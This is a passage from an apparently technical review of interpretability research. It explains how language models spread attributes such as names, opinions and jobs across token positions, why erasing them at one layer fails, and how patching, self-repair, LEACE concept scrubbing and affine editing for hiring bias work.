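Guidance explains less about the other three templates. In those, the cut hardly changed the final position's peak attention to the name, yet the model still often gave a different form of the name. The context tokens may hold something about the wording, such as whether the name is a surname, or the cut may have changed attention weights that the researchers missed by measuring only the strongest head in each layer. He et al. conclude only that reproducing the exact tokens and recovering the person require different computations.

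### Where in the network the look-up happens

He and colleagues also located the layers that perform the look-up. In a test they call *genie-in-a-bottle*, the model has access to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers:

1. They run the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window and save the state at the name.
2. They insert that state into a prompt with a placeholder instead of the name, run it through the window and save the state at the final position.
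3. They insert this second state into a fresh run with the placeholder and let the model finish its answer.

The context tokens can't read the name's position in any of these runs, so the final position has to read the name directly, within the window. This never worked with windows in the first half of the network. It worked well around layer 20 and again near the end, but less well around layer 24. Cutting attention to the name in windows of eight layers gave a matching result, with little damage in the first half and the most in two separate groups of late layers.

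The genie-in-a-bottle results cover only single-token names in four of the five templates. They exclude prompts where the model already failed when the context tokens couldn't read the name, so they show how the look-up works when it doesn't depend on guidance from those tokens.

### Descriptions that may hold the name

He and colleagues then asked whether some tokens do store the name. They added a short description after it, as in "Einstein, a physicist", and again cut the final position off from the name.

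| Added after the name | Correct answers with the name cut off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | very few |
| A fitting description ("a physicist") | substantially more, though most answers were still wrong |
| Another person's description | no more than with nothing |
| "a human" | hardly any more |

They infer that a true description closely associated with the person can hold a copy of the name. This is plausible because information about Einstein at the word "physicist" helps a model predict what comes next, and under the breadcrumbs hypothesis that is enough to make the model copy the information there.

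Guessing could produce much the same table, however. He et al. chose descriptions that fit more than one person so that the model couldn't guess the name. But many of the names belong to the most famous people in their field, and a model given only "a physicist" might well output "Einstein". That guess would be wrong for most physicists, and the model couldn't guess the name from "a human" or someone else's profession. A prompt with the same description after a placeholder would show how often guessing works, but none of the four conditions they compared used one.

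### Why BERT and Qwen3 give different answers

Both groups removed attention weights after the softmax, so a difference in method doesn't explain why Qwen3 needed the direct route and BERT didn't. There are at least three other explanations.

BERT has no causal mask, so every token in the sentence, including those before the noun, can pick up the noun's number and pass it on to the verb. In Qwen3, only tokens after the name can relay information about it, and in the list template few words besides the instruction come after the name.

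The properties also differ in how much information they contain. Grammatical number is a single bit, singular or plural. Picking out one of 100 names takes at least $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and the model needs more than that because it has no list of 100 names. Number is also useful at many positions, since it affects pronouns and other verbs, whereas the fact that the friend is Einstein would be of little use at the tokens of "What is my friend's name?" Copying number widely is therefore more useful than copying the name, and takes fewer bits.

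Studying how a causal model processes grammatical number would separate these two explanations. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied this in Gemma 2B, using sentences that begin like "The executive that embarrassed" and later need "has" or "have". In the middle layers, patching in the states at "that" and "embarrassed" from a version whose subject had the opposite number affected the model's verb prediction. Neither word shows whether the subject is singular or plural, so the number must have come from "executive".

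The head with the largest effect on the final position, in layer 13, attended broadly to the context. Another important head, in layer 17, focused on the subject noun. This looks like a mixture of reading copies and looking up the source in Gemma, which can't attend to later tokens. It suggests that the kind of property matters more than the direction of reading. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't cut attention, so their results don't show how well Gemma would perform with either route alone.

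The third explanation is that model families differ in whether they use stored copies or look up the source. In Ma and Rui's rhyming couplets, Qwen3-32B also relied on the source word rather than the copy at the newline, while Gemma-3-27B used the copy. Both models did the same task, so the kind of property can't be the only factor. Cutting attention to a noun in Qwen3, or to a name in Gemma, would be a fairly easy way to test this explanation further.

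The wording of a sentence also matters, even with the same model and property. Hao and Linzen compared "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with "The author that admires the teachers is happy". In the first, only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Editing that one position in any of layers 0 to 6 made nearly all the verbs wrong, and BERT kept relying on it until about layer 9. In the second, the verb "admires" also shows the number, and editing "author" had no effect, either alone or together with "admires".

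The directions Hao and Linzen fitted on subjects may have missed the number at "admires" because verbs encode it differently. That can't be the full explanation, since the same directions worked at layer 8 when Hao and Linzen edited every position. Some other tokens must have held the number in a form those directions captured. By the strict definition, "admires" is a second source, not a copy, but it seems to have made BERT spread the information more widely. Natural text has many such cues, which may be one reason indirect routes worked so well in Lasri and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences.

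A user's opinion resembles grammatical number in some ways, since a choice among four letters is only two bits and a conversation often repeats or implies it. A job such as "nurse" falls between an opinion and a name, because later tokens may need only a rough version of it. These comparisons suggest that copies of an opinion are more likely than copies of a name, but none of the studies above made the two cuts for an opinion or a job.

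### Emotions that return when they are needed

A model could also track an attribute over a long text without copying it to every token, by retrieving it whenever it becomes relevant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they averaged the model's states over stories about a character who feels that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then measured how strongly new states pointed in the resulting direction.

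The emotion representations were mostly local, meaning that a state represents the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. When a prompt described two people feeling different emotions, a later word referring to one of them, such as "her", had little of that person's emotion in the early layers. The emotion appeared in the later layers, so the model seems to have looked it up when the person was mentioned again.

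Some information about emotion did persist between mentions. One prompt said that a marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the model's states during this shared sentence differed between the two versions. The difference was largest at "throwing", stayed small but present through the rest of the sentence, and rose again at the colon just before the model's reply.

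Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion. They wrote dialogues in which characters expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something else, and trained a probe to pick the right emotion out of 15. It was correct 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, against 7% by chance. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages with the strongest response had little to do with emotion. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

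They suggest that if the model does keep a lasting record, it may be non-linear, or it may be in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. The second possibility would be a look-up rather than a copy at every position. But these experiments mostly read states and did not cut attention, so the emotion at "her" could have come from the word that stated it or from a copy in between. Even the faint difference across the party sentence could come from copies or from each token attending directly to "good" or "hard".

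## Why an edit at one position or one layer misses copies

An engineer who wants a model to ignore the user's job might erase it from the state at "nurse". Whether this works depends on how far the information has already spread. In each layer, information at a position can stay there or move to a later position through attention. We can treat the grid of states as a graph and count the *routes*, the different sequences of these steps from the source to the final position.

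### Counting the routes

Suppose the model has $L$ layers and the final position is $d$ places after the source. A route moves forward by $s_1$ places in the first layer, $s_2$ in the second and so on. Any of these numbers can be zero, and together they must add up to $d$:

$$s_1+s_2+\dots+s_L=d$$

We can write a route as a row of $d$ stars, one for each place moved, with $L-1$ bars to separate the layers. With three layers and a distance of three, ★★|★| means two places in the first layer, one in the second and none in the third. The row has $L+d-1$ symbols, and choosing which $d$ of them are stars fixes the route. The number of routes is therefore

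$$\binom{L+d-1}{d}$$

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count to analyse why transformers favour some positions over others.

With $L=3$ and $d=3$ there are 10 routes. Three of them jump straight from the source to the final position, in the first, second or third layer, so they are look-ups. The other seven leave a copy at one or both of the positions in between. (This count is larger than the number of sets of intermediate tokens, because it also distinguishes the layers at which the information moves.)

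The table shows how many of the ten routes pass through each state:

| States | Source | One place later | Two places later | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the engineer erases the job perfectly from the source before layer 1, the edit blocks all ten routes. The same edit blocks only four routes after layer 1 and one after layer 2. Editing a different position doesn't help much, because no state between the first and last rows lies on more than four routes.

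A model with $L = 32$ layers has about 1.1 billion routes from the source to a position $d = 10$ places later. Editing the source after layer $k$ affects $\binom{L-k+d-1}{d}$ of them, which is 76% after layer 1, 42% after layer 3 and 0.3% after layer 16.

Editing a word's representation at the earliest layer, before later positions copy from it, is equivalent to changing the word in the prompt. This works only if the engineer knows every source of the information. A user who never writes "nurse" may still mention patients, night shifts and a hospital, and information about the user's job spreads to later positions from each of those words.

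### Routes and amounts of information

The formula counts routes but doesn't measure how much information each one carries. Suppose every jump passes on a tenth of the signal, and a state keeps all of it when the information stays at the same position. In the small example, the three look-ups carry $3\times0.1=0.3$, the six routes with two jumps carry $6\times0.01=0.06$, and the one with three jumps carries 0.001. The look-ups are three of the ten routes but carry 83% of the signal. An edit of the source after layer 1 misses six of the ten routes, but only 39% of the signal.

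Theories of position bias show how much these weights matter. Wu, Wang and colleagues proved that in a deep enough stack of attention layers, almost all of the influence on any token comes from the first token, which has the most routes to later positions. Their model had no residual connections, which carry each token's state forward to the next layer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) added these connections to a model of an untrained network that attends evenly to everything before each token. The possible routes were the same, but the last token kept a large influence on its own final state, and tokens in the middle had the least.

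*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared such calculations with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Weighting the routes by both attention and residual connections, in a mix that adapts to each layer, reduced the average error by about 85% compared with using attention alone. Even a good weighting leaves out the direction in which each head writes, so two strong routes could partly cancel at the end. The count indicates how many places could hold a copy, though most of them may hold almost nothing.

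### Removing the attribute from a whole layer

Every row of the table adds up to ten because each route passes through exactly one state per layer. Perfectly removing the information at every position after any one layer therefore blocks all ten routes.

No information can bypass such an edit. In the transformer equations given in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), each layer reads only the states that the layer below produced. Residual connections don't skip a layer either, since they carry information forward inside the edited states. The model computes everything above the edited layer from those states, so if they contain no information about the user's job, the output can't contain any either.

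The condition applies to all the states jointly. Suppose a user is choosing between (B) and (C) and writes "I disagree with my sister, who thinks it's (C)." One state may encode that the user disagrees and another that the sister prefers (C). If users agree with their sisters half the time, and sisters are split evenly between the two answers, neither state alone is enough to predict the user's opinion better than chance, but the two together determine it. An eraser that treats each position separately could therefore leave both states unchanged.

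After the last layer, the next token depends only on the state at the final position, so an edit there would be enough to remove the influence of the user's opinion on that token. But by then the state mostly encodes which token comes next, so it may be impossible to remove the opinion without also removing the answer.

### Why a single-layer edit fails in practice

The usual tools are linear, so they don't achieve the perfect removal that the argument requires. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average state. But groups with the same average can differ in other ways. Suppose that along one direction the states of nurses are +1 or −1, equally often, and the states of teachers are all 0. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe fails. A pair of neurons in the next MLP could compute

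$$\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)=|x|$$

which is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every teacher, and a linear probe would then succeed again. The neurons don't need to have developed for this purpose. Networks contain thousands of non-linear units, and some of them may respond differently to the two groups by chance. *LEACE* offers no general remedy, and conjectures that preventing all non-linear recovery without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

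Correlated cues cause a different problem, because a later layer can infer the job again from "patients" or "night shift", much as a model can infer an applicant's race from the name of a college. An eraser fitted to erase the job removes some of what these words contribute, but it must leave most of their meaning intact, or the model could not understand the text.

An experiment on short biographies shows how much useful information can survive a successful linear erasure. *LEACE* used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession from BERT's final state. It measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of a profession, and combined the gaps across professions. Erasing gender reduced the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased states raised it to 0.158, even though the classifier was linear.

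This is consistent with the theorem. Erasure makes the average state the same for women and men overall, but the averages can still differ within a profession, such as among nurses or surgeons, and the gap is measured within professions. A language model's later layers aren't refitted after an edit, so they may be worse than this new classifier at using the information that remains.

### Stale keys and values

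The argument about whole layers also holds only if the edit covers every position that later tokens can attend to. In a chatbot, an edit can easily miss some of these positions because the key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

Suppose the nurse introduces herself in 13 tokens, and the engineer then switches on perfect erasure of information about her job after layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Each new token's state loses that information at layer 16, but layers 17 to 32 still have cached keys and values for the first 13 tokens, computed from states that contained it. A head in layer 17 can read them and write the information back into the new token's state, one layer after the erasure. Counting one head per layer, the 16 upper layers hold 208 stale key-value pairs for those 13 tokens.

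The engineer has to rerun the introduction with the erasure switched on, so that the layers above it store new keys and values. The erasure also has to stay on for later tokens, because the layers below it still hold the job, and attention in those layers can copy it to each new token.

### Parts of speech that return in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether later layers recover what an edit at one layer removes. They erased information such as a word's part of speech from one layer of BERT, ran the remaining layers and trained new probes on each. Their eraser, like the one Lasri and colleagues used for grammatical number, removed the directions that a series of linear probes relied on.

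They did this both for words that BERT could see and for words hidden behind a mask:

| Word | Layer of the erasure | Probes at later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | One of the first seven | 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure |
| Visible | A later one | 17 to 46 points less accurate |
| Masked | The second | 33% to 42% accurate, where always guessing the commonest class gives 32% |

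When the word was visible, the effect of erasing information at an early layer had largely disappeared by later layers. The simplest explanation is that the state still identified the word. If a state has lost the label "determiner" but still represents "the", later layers can recompute the label from the word. Edits at later layers lasted better, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild the information.

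When a word is masked, the model cannot use the word's identity to recover its part of speech. After part of speech was erased at layer 2, probes at later layers could detect little of it, so recovery is not inevitable. For masked words, early erasure was harder to recover from than late erasure, the opposite of the pattern for visible words. Elazar and colleagues had no firm explanation for the difference.

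The experiment can't show where the returning information came from. It may have remained in the word's own state in a non-linear form, or attention may have brought it from other positions. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens unedited, including the classification token, so the erasure skipped at least two positions. The probes show that the part of speech became readable again, but they don't show whether BERT used it.

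*LEACE* repeated the single-layer erasure of part of speech on visible words with its own method, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words changed only mildly until layer 8. Erasing at layer 11 caused the largest drop, and that was also the most damaging layer for visible words in Elazar and colleagues' experiment. This fits the idea that the model makes up for early erasures but has too few layers left to make up for late ones. It would also fit if BERT didn't use the part of speech until the later layers.

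The original method also removed a lot of unrelated information, which complicates the comparison. In the *LEACE* replication, it removed 360 dimensions from each state and had its largest effect at layer 6, while the newer method removed 17. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the same problem with masked words. To remove the labels for grammatical relations, the original method removed 738 directions, and BERT's accuracy at predicting the masked word fell from 57% to 17%. Removing as many random directions lowered it even further, to 9%.

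Mean projection used only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 45%, while 41 random directions had almost no effect. Part of the near-total loss after erasure at layer 2 could therefore be general damage to the state. The 2025 results concern word prediction and don't include a new test of recovery at later layers.

### Three copies, any one of which is enough

Redundant copies also mislead researchers trying to find which positions matter. Suppose a model stores the user's opinion "B" at three positions, the closing bracket and two in the question that follows. Any one copy is enough to make the model answer (B), and it answers (D) only when all three are missing.

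| Copies removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | (B) |
| Any one | (B) |
| Any two | (B) |
| All three | (D) |

A researcher who removes the three copies one at a time or in pairs will give each a score of zero, even though together they account for the whole effect of the opinion. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The nurse's prompt has 18 positions from the closing bracket to the end, which makes $2^{18}-1=262{,}143$ possible sets at a single layer.

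Some apparent redundancy arises only because the experiment measures the model's answer instead of its logits. Suppose that without any copies, (D) leads (B) by 2 logits, and that each copy adds 3 logits to (B). With all three copies, (B) leads by 7. Removing them one by one reduces (B)'s lead to 4, then 1, then −2. The answer changes only at the last step, as in the table, although each copy contributes the same amount.

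Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that all-or-nothing measures can make important contributors look irrelevant in this way, and they recommend measuring the difference between logits instead. With that measure, the copies in the second example would no longer look redundant. Removing strictly redundant copies would still leave the logits unchanged until the last copy was gone.

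### Breaking and restoring

Patching can run in either direction between a *clean* run, in which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a *corrupted* run, in which it doesn't. Here, the model follows the opinion in the clean run, and the corrupted run uses the same prompt without the opinion. Inserting corrupted states into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising*, tests whether the clean states they replace are necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* inserts clean states into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient.

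Noising any one of the three copies changes nothing, because the other two remain, while denoising any one restores the answer (B). The single-position scores add up to 0% of the effect under noising and 300% under denoising, so the sum is meaningless in both cases.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, which switches on if any of its inputs is on. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, so the results are reversed. Noising one input breaks the behaviour, while denoising one has no effect because the others are still corrupted. For example, a model might need both "nurse" from one position and "night shift" from another to conclude that the user works in a hospital at night.

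A successful denoising test doesn't prove redundancy. If the opinion passes from the comma to a noun and then to the final position, restoring any one of the three states will restore the answer, because each passes the opinion on to the next. Running both tests separates the cases, at least when the effects are clear-cut:

| How the position is involved | Noise this position alone | Restore this position alone |
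|---|---|---|
| One link in a single chain | behaviour breaks | behaviour returns |
| One of several redundant copies | no change | behaviour returns |
| One of several inputs that are all needed | behaviour breaks | no change |
| Unused copy | no change | no change |

Noising alone cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise recommends patching from clean to corrupted runs to find components that redundancy makes unnecessary.

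Another option is to remove the obvious candidates first and then test the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this with attention heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found three main heads that supply the name and eight backup heads that can take over from them. Removing heads one at a time ranked the backups only slightly above other heads, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after removing the main three raised the AUC to 0.94. The same approach should work for copies at different positions, although this experiment did not test that.

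### Redundancy and self-repair

Backup heads also complicate such edits because some contribute more after an edit than before it. In *self-repair*, later components change their output, which partly compensates for the edit. Redundant copies, by contrast, exist before the edit, and the component that reads them can produce the same output as before.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed substantially more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect and describe it as more than redundancy.

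It was unclear whether the later layer had restored the missing information or only its effect on the answer. If the later layer only makes up for lost confidence in the answer, an edit meant to remove an attribute may in fact have removed it.

### How much models repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two changes. A head's *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would lower that logit by the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change and the expected one:

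$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, or 60% of the direct effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra paper's figure of 70% for compensation and note that the remaining 30% is usually enough to make an important component visible. Rushing and Nanda found no constant rate when they removed single heads from seven models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

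*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured repair in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads together. The repair totalled 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 of this, not counting a set of heads that normally suppress the answer. Most of the rest came from those heads suppressing the answer less and from the final normalisation.

Normalisation can repair an answer even when no component responds to the damage. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head's output often makes the state smaller, so dividing by the smaller number leaves everything else larger. A 2% increase in scale would raise a logit of 15 by $0.02\times15=0.3$, which is enough to explain the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% to this mechanism, but they sometimes mean 30% of the repair and sometimes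 30% of the head's direct effect, and they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

Removing a component can also have little effect because a later component normally counteracts it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small even though the neuron supplied no information about the answer and there was no second copy.

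Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They gave four models true and false statements, and in each found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the model's ability to tell them apart. They then weakened the neurons' signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. With $\lambda=1$ the signal is intact, with $\lambda=0$ it is absent, and with $\lambda=-1$ it points the other way. Between those limits, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

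$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The contribution of a backup component that activates only after damage should stay flat while the signal is fairly strong and rise only once the signal is lost. Ahmad and colleagues instead found a reliable slope between contribution and signal strength in 68 of the 81 later components they examined. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68, so these components already opposed the signal before it was weakened, and opposed it less as it weakened.

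The components were chosen for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for a whole model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that was checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because changing one or two neurons affects the size of a state less than replacing a whole head's output does.

The equation can also separate redundancy from self-repair. The slope $\gamma$ measures how a component reacts to the damaged signal. The constant "own" is what the component contributes when that signal is absent. Any information about truth in this constant must have arrived by another route, so a redundant copy would show up there.

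For the nurse's prompt, this suggests gradually removing the job from one position and recording the later heads' output at each step. If the output stays the same, the heads probably have another copy to read. If it grows in the same direction, the model may be repairing the answer, and the researcher would still need to check whether the job itself has been restored. None of these studies ran that test on a user's job or opinion. The measurements of self-repair come from removing heads, layers and neurons, so they don't show how strongly a model would respond to erasing a single attribute.

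## Removing an attribute at every position and layer

After a linear eraser hides an attribute at one layer, later layers can often rebuild it. Concept scrubbing therefore uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to erase the attribute at every layer.

### How LEACE hides an attribute from linear probes

*LEACE* proves that an attribute is linearly guarded, meaning hidden from linear probes, exactly when all groups have the same average state. To hide the user's job, for example, the average state must be the same for nurses and teachers.

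Equal averages are enough because a probe that outputs $b+w^\top x$ for a state $x$ then can't beat a constant guess. The probe's average output for nurses is its output at the nurses' average state, and the same is true for teachers. If the two average states are equal, the probe gives both groups the same output on average. The usual loss functions are convex, so always guessing that average output does at least as well as the probe. If the average states differ, a probe can beat the constant guess by letting its output vary slightly with a state's position along the line between them.

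Equal averages also mean that the label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the state. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between the states $X$ and the labels $Z$. An edit that multiplies every state by a matrix $A$ turns it into $A\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the edit works exactly when that product is zero. Deleting the whole state would also satisfy this. LEACE is the solution that changes the states least, measured by average squared distance:

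$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

- $x$ is the state before the edit, $r(x)$ the state after it, and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ the average state.
- $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the *whitening* matrix, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the states. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ projects a vector onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening.
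- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists.

Reading from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, whitens the result, keeps only the part that varies with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the state. For an attribute with two values, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a single vector $c$. If $\Sigma_{XX}$ has an inverse, the formula becomes

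$$r(x)=x-c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{c^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c}$$

so the edit removes one dimension from a state that may have thousands.

A two-dimensional example, adapted from *LEACE*, shows what the whitening achieves. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 and is unrelated to the job. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 for nurses and the first minus 1 for teachers.

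| Job | Original state | Second coordinate set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Nurse | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Teacher | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Teacher | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average is (0, 1) for nurses and (0, −1) for teachers, so these averages differ only in the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero hides the job, with an average squared change of 2. With $c=(0,1)$, the LEACE formula replaces the second coordinate with the first. This hides the job just as well with an average squared change of 1, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that is unrelated to the job.

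Nurses and teachers end up with the same two points, so even a non-linear probe would fail to tell them apart here. LEACE doesn't guarantee this in general.

### Fitting the layers in order

Concept scrubbing fits one eraser per layer:

1. Run a large sample of labelled text through the embedding step and collect the states that enter the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to those states and apply it to them.
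3. Run the first layer on the edited states to get the states that enter the second.
4. Fit a new eraser to these, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

Once fitted, the erasers need no labels, so they can run on new text.

Each eraser is fitted with the earlier ones already applied, because each edit changes the states that later layers receive. Fitting all the erasers at once on the unedited model would be simpler, but could miss some of the information. Suppose the first eraser removes the job attribute, and the first layer's MLP recovers some of it from a non-linear trace and writes it in a new direction. An eraser fitted to the states that then enter the second layer will cover that direction, but one fitted to the unedited model's states may not.

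The eraser in the original part-of-speech experiments on BERT was too destructive to use at every layer. According to *LEACE*, using it at several layers makes a model output gibberish. Scrubbing still takes a lot of storage or computation to fit. Storing the states of every token took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them at each layer avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

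### Scrubbing parts of speech

*LEACE* tested scrubbing on three LLaMA and four Pythia models. An automatic tagger labelled each token's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The paper fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and applied them at the input of every layer. It then measured the models' next-token prediction loss on another 4.2 million tokens, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

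As a control, the experiment removed as many random directions at every layer as the real eraser did. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
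| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech more than doubled the loss in every model, while random erasure had almost no effect. *LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. A cruder eraser, which also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss further, to between 3.16 and 4.69 bits. Using only that eraser would have exaggerated the models' reliance on part of speech.

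LEACE may exaggerate it too. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only information about nouns and verbs should still predict common words like "the" more often than rare ones, so the edit probably disrupted other things as well. The random control rules out damage from the number of dimensions removed, but random directions are usually less important to the model than the ones that carry grammatical information.

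The labels also limit what the experiment can show about copies, because each one describes the token at its own position. In "I am a nurse.", the state at "nurse" has the label *noun* and the state at the full stop has the label *punctuation*. If attention has copied the fact that the previous word was a noun onto the full stop, the fitting does not target that copy. The experiment therefore tests removing a token's attribute from the states at its own position at every layer, but does not show whether scrubbing also removes that attribute from the states of other tokens.

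To target copies, each token's label must describe the whole prompt. Every token in the nurse's prompt would have the label "nurse", including the full stop and the words of the question.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used labels of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had models screen job applicants and compared decisions on the same résumé when the name and pronouns were changed to suggest a different race or gender. With short prompts that warned against bias, the gaps in interview rates were small. When the prompts also described a real company or included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the warnings stopped working and the gaps reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

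Editing states requires access to the model's internals, so they applied their remedy to four open models, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. To find the directions for race and gender, they used a separate set of synthetic prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending. For each attribute $d$ and layer, they averaged the states at all token positions over the prompts from each group. Let $r_{d,+}$ and $r_{d,-}$ be the two averages, for example for White and Black applicants. The direction is

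$$u_d=\frac{\tilde d}{\lVert\tilde d\rVert},\qquad \tilde d=\frac{r_{d,+}-r_{d,-}}{\sigma_d+\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma_d$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate, the division is coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then found the midpoint between the groups along this direction and moved every state to it:

$$b_d=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_{d,+},u_d\rangle+\langle r_{d,-},u_d\rangle\big),\qquad v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

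Here $v$ is a state before the edit, $v'$ is the state after it, and the sum runs over race and gender. The edit applies at every position and layer. It is an example of *affine concept editing*, which sets a state's component along a direction to a chosen value rather than to zero.

Using the midpoint instead of zero matters when both groups lie far from zero. If their averages along $u$ are 9.9 and 10.1, setting the component to zero moves every state by about 10 to remove a difference of 0.2, while setting it to 10 barely moves them. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. This may be because the Gemma-3 models have unusually large states.

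With the edit in place, the hiring gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The unedited models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap. The race direction came from unrelated prompts that never mentioned these colleges, so this result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college names, although the names can also signal prestige or region.

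Even with these small gaps, the edit may have left some linear information about race. Rescaling the coordinates changes the direction, so the edit doesn't generally make the group averages equal. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the edit removes (1.2, 0.4) of the difference and leaves (−0.2, 0.6), which a linear probe could still use. The procedure also doesn't refit later layers after editing earlier ones. Karvonen and Marks say they aim to reduce biased decisions, and they don't claim to remove every trace of race and gender.

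A model can also represent differences that don't show in its behaviour. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly a model's states pointed in a direction for user expertise. Gemma-2-2B's states did so more strongly for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, although race had little effect on the reading level of the answers. The direction could still influence decisions. In a hiring task, pushing Llama-3-8B's states against this direction lowered its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

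### An edit at the last token only

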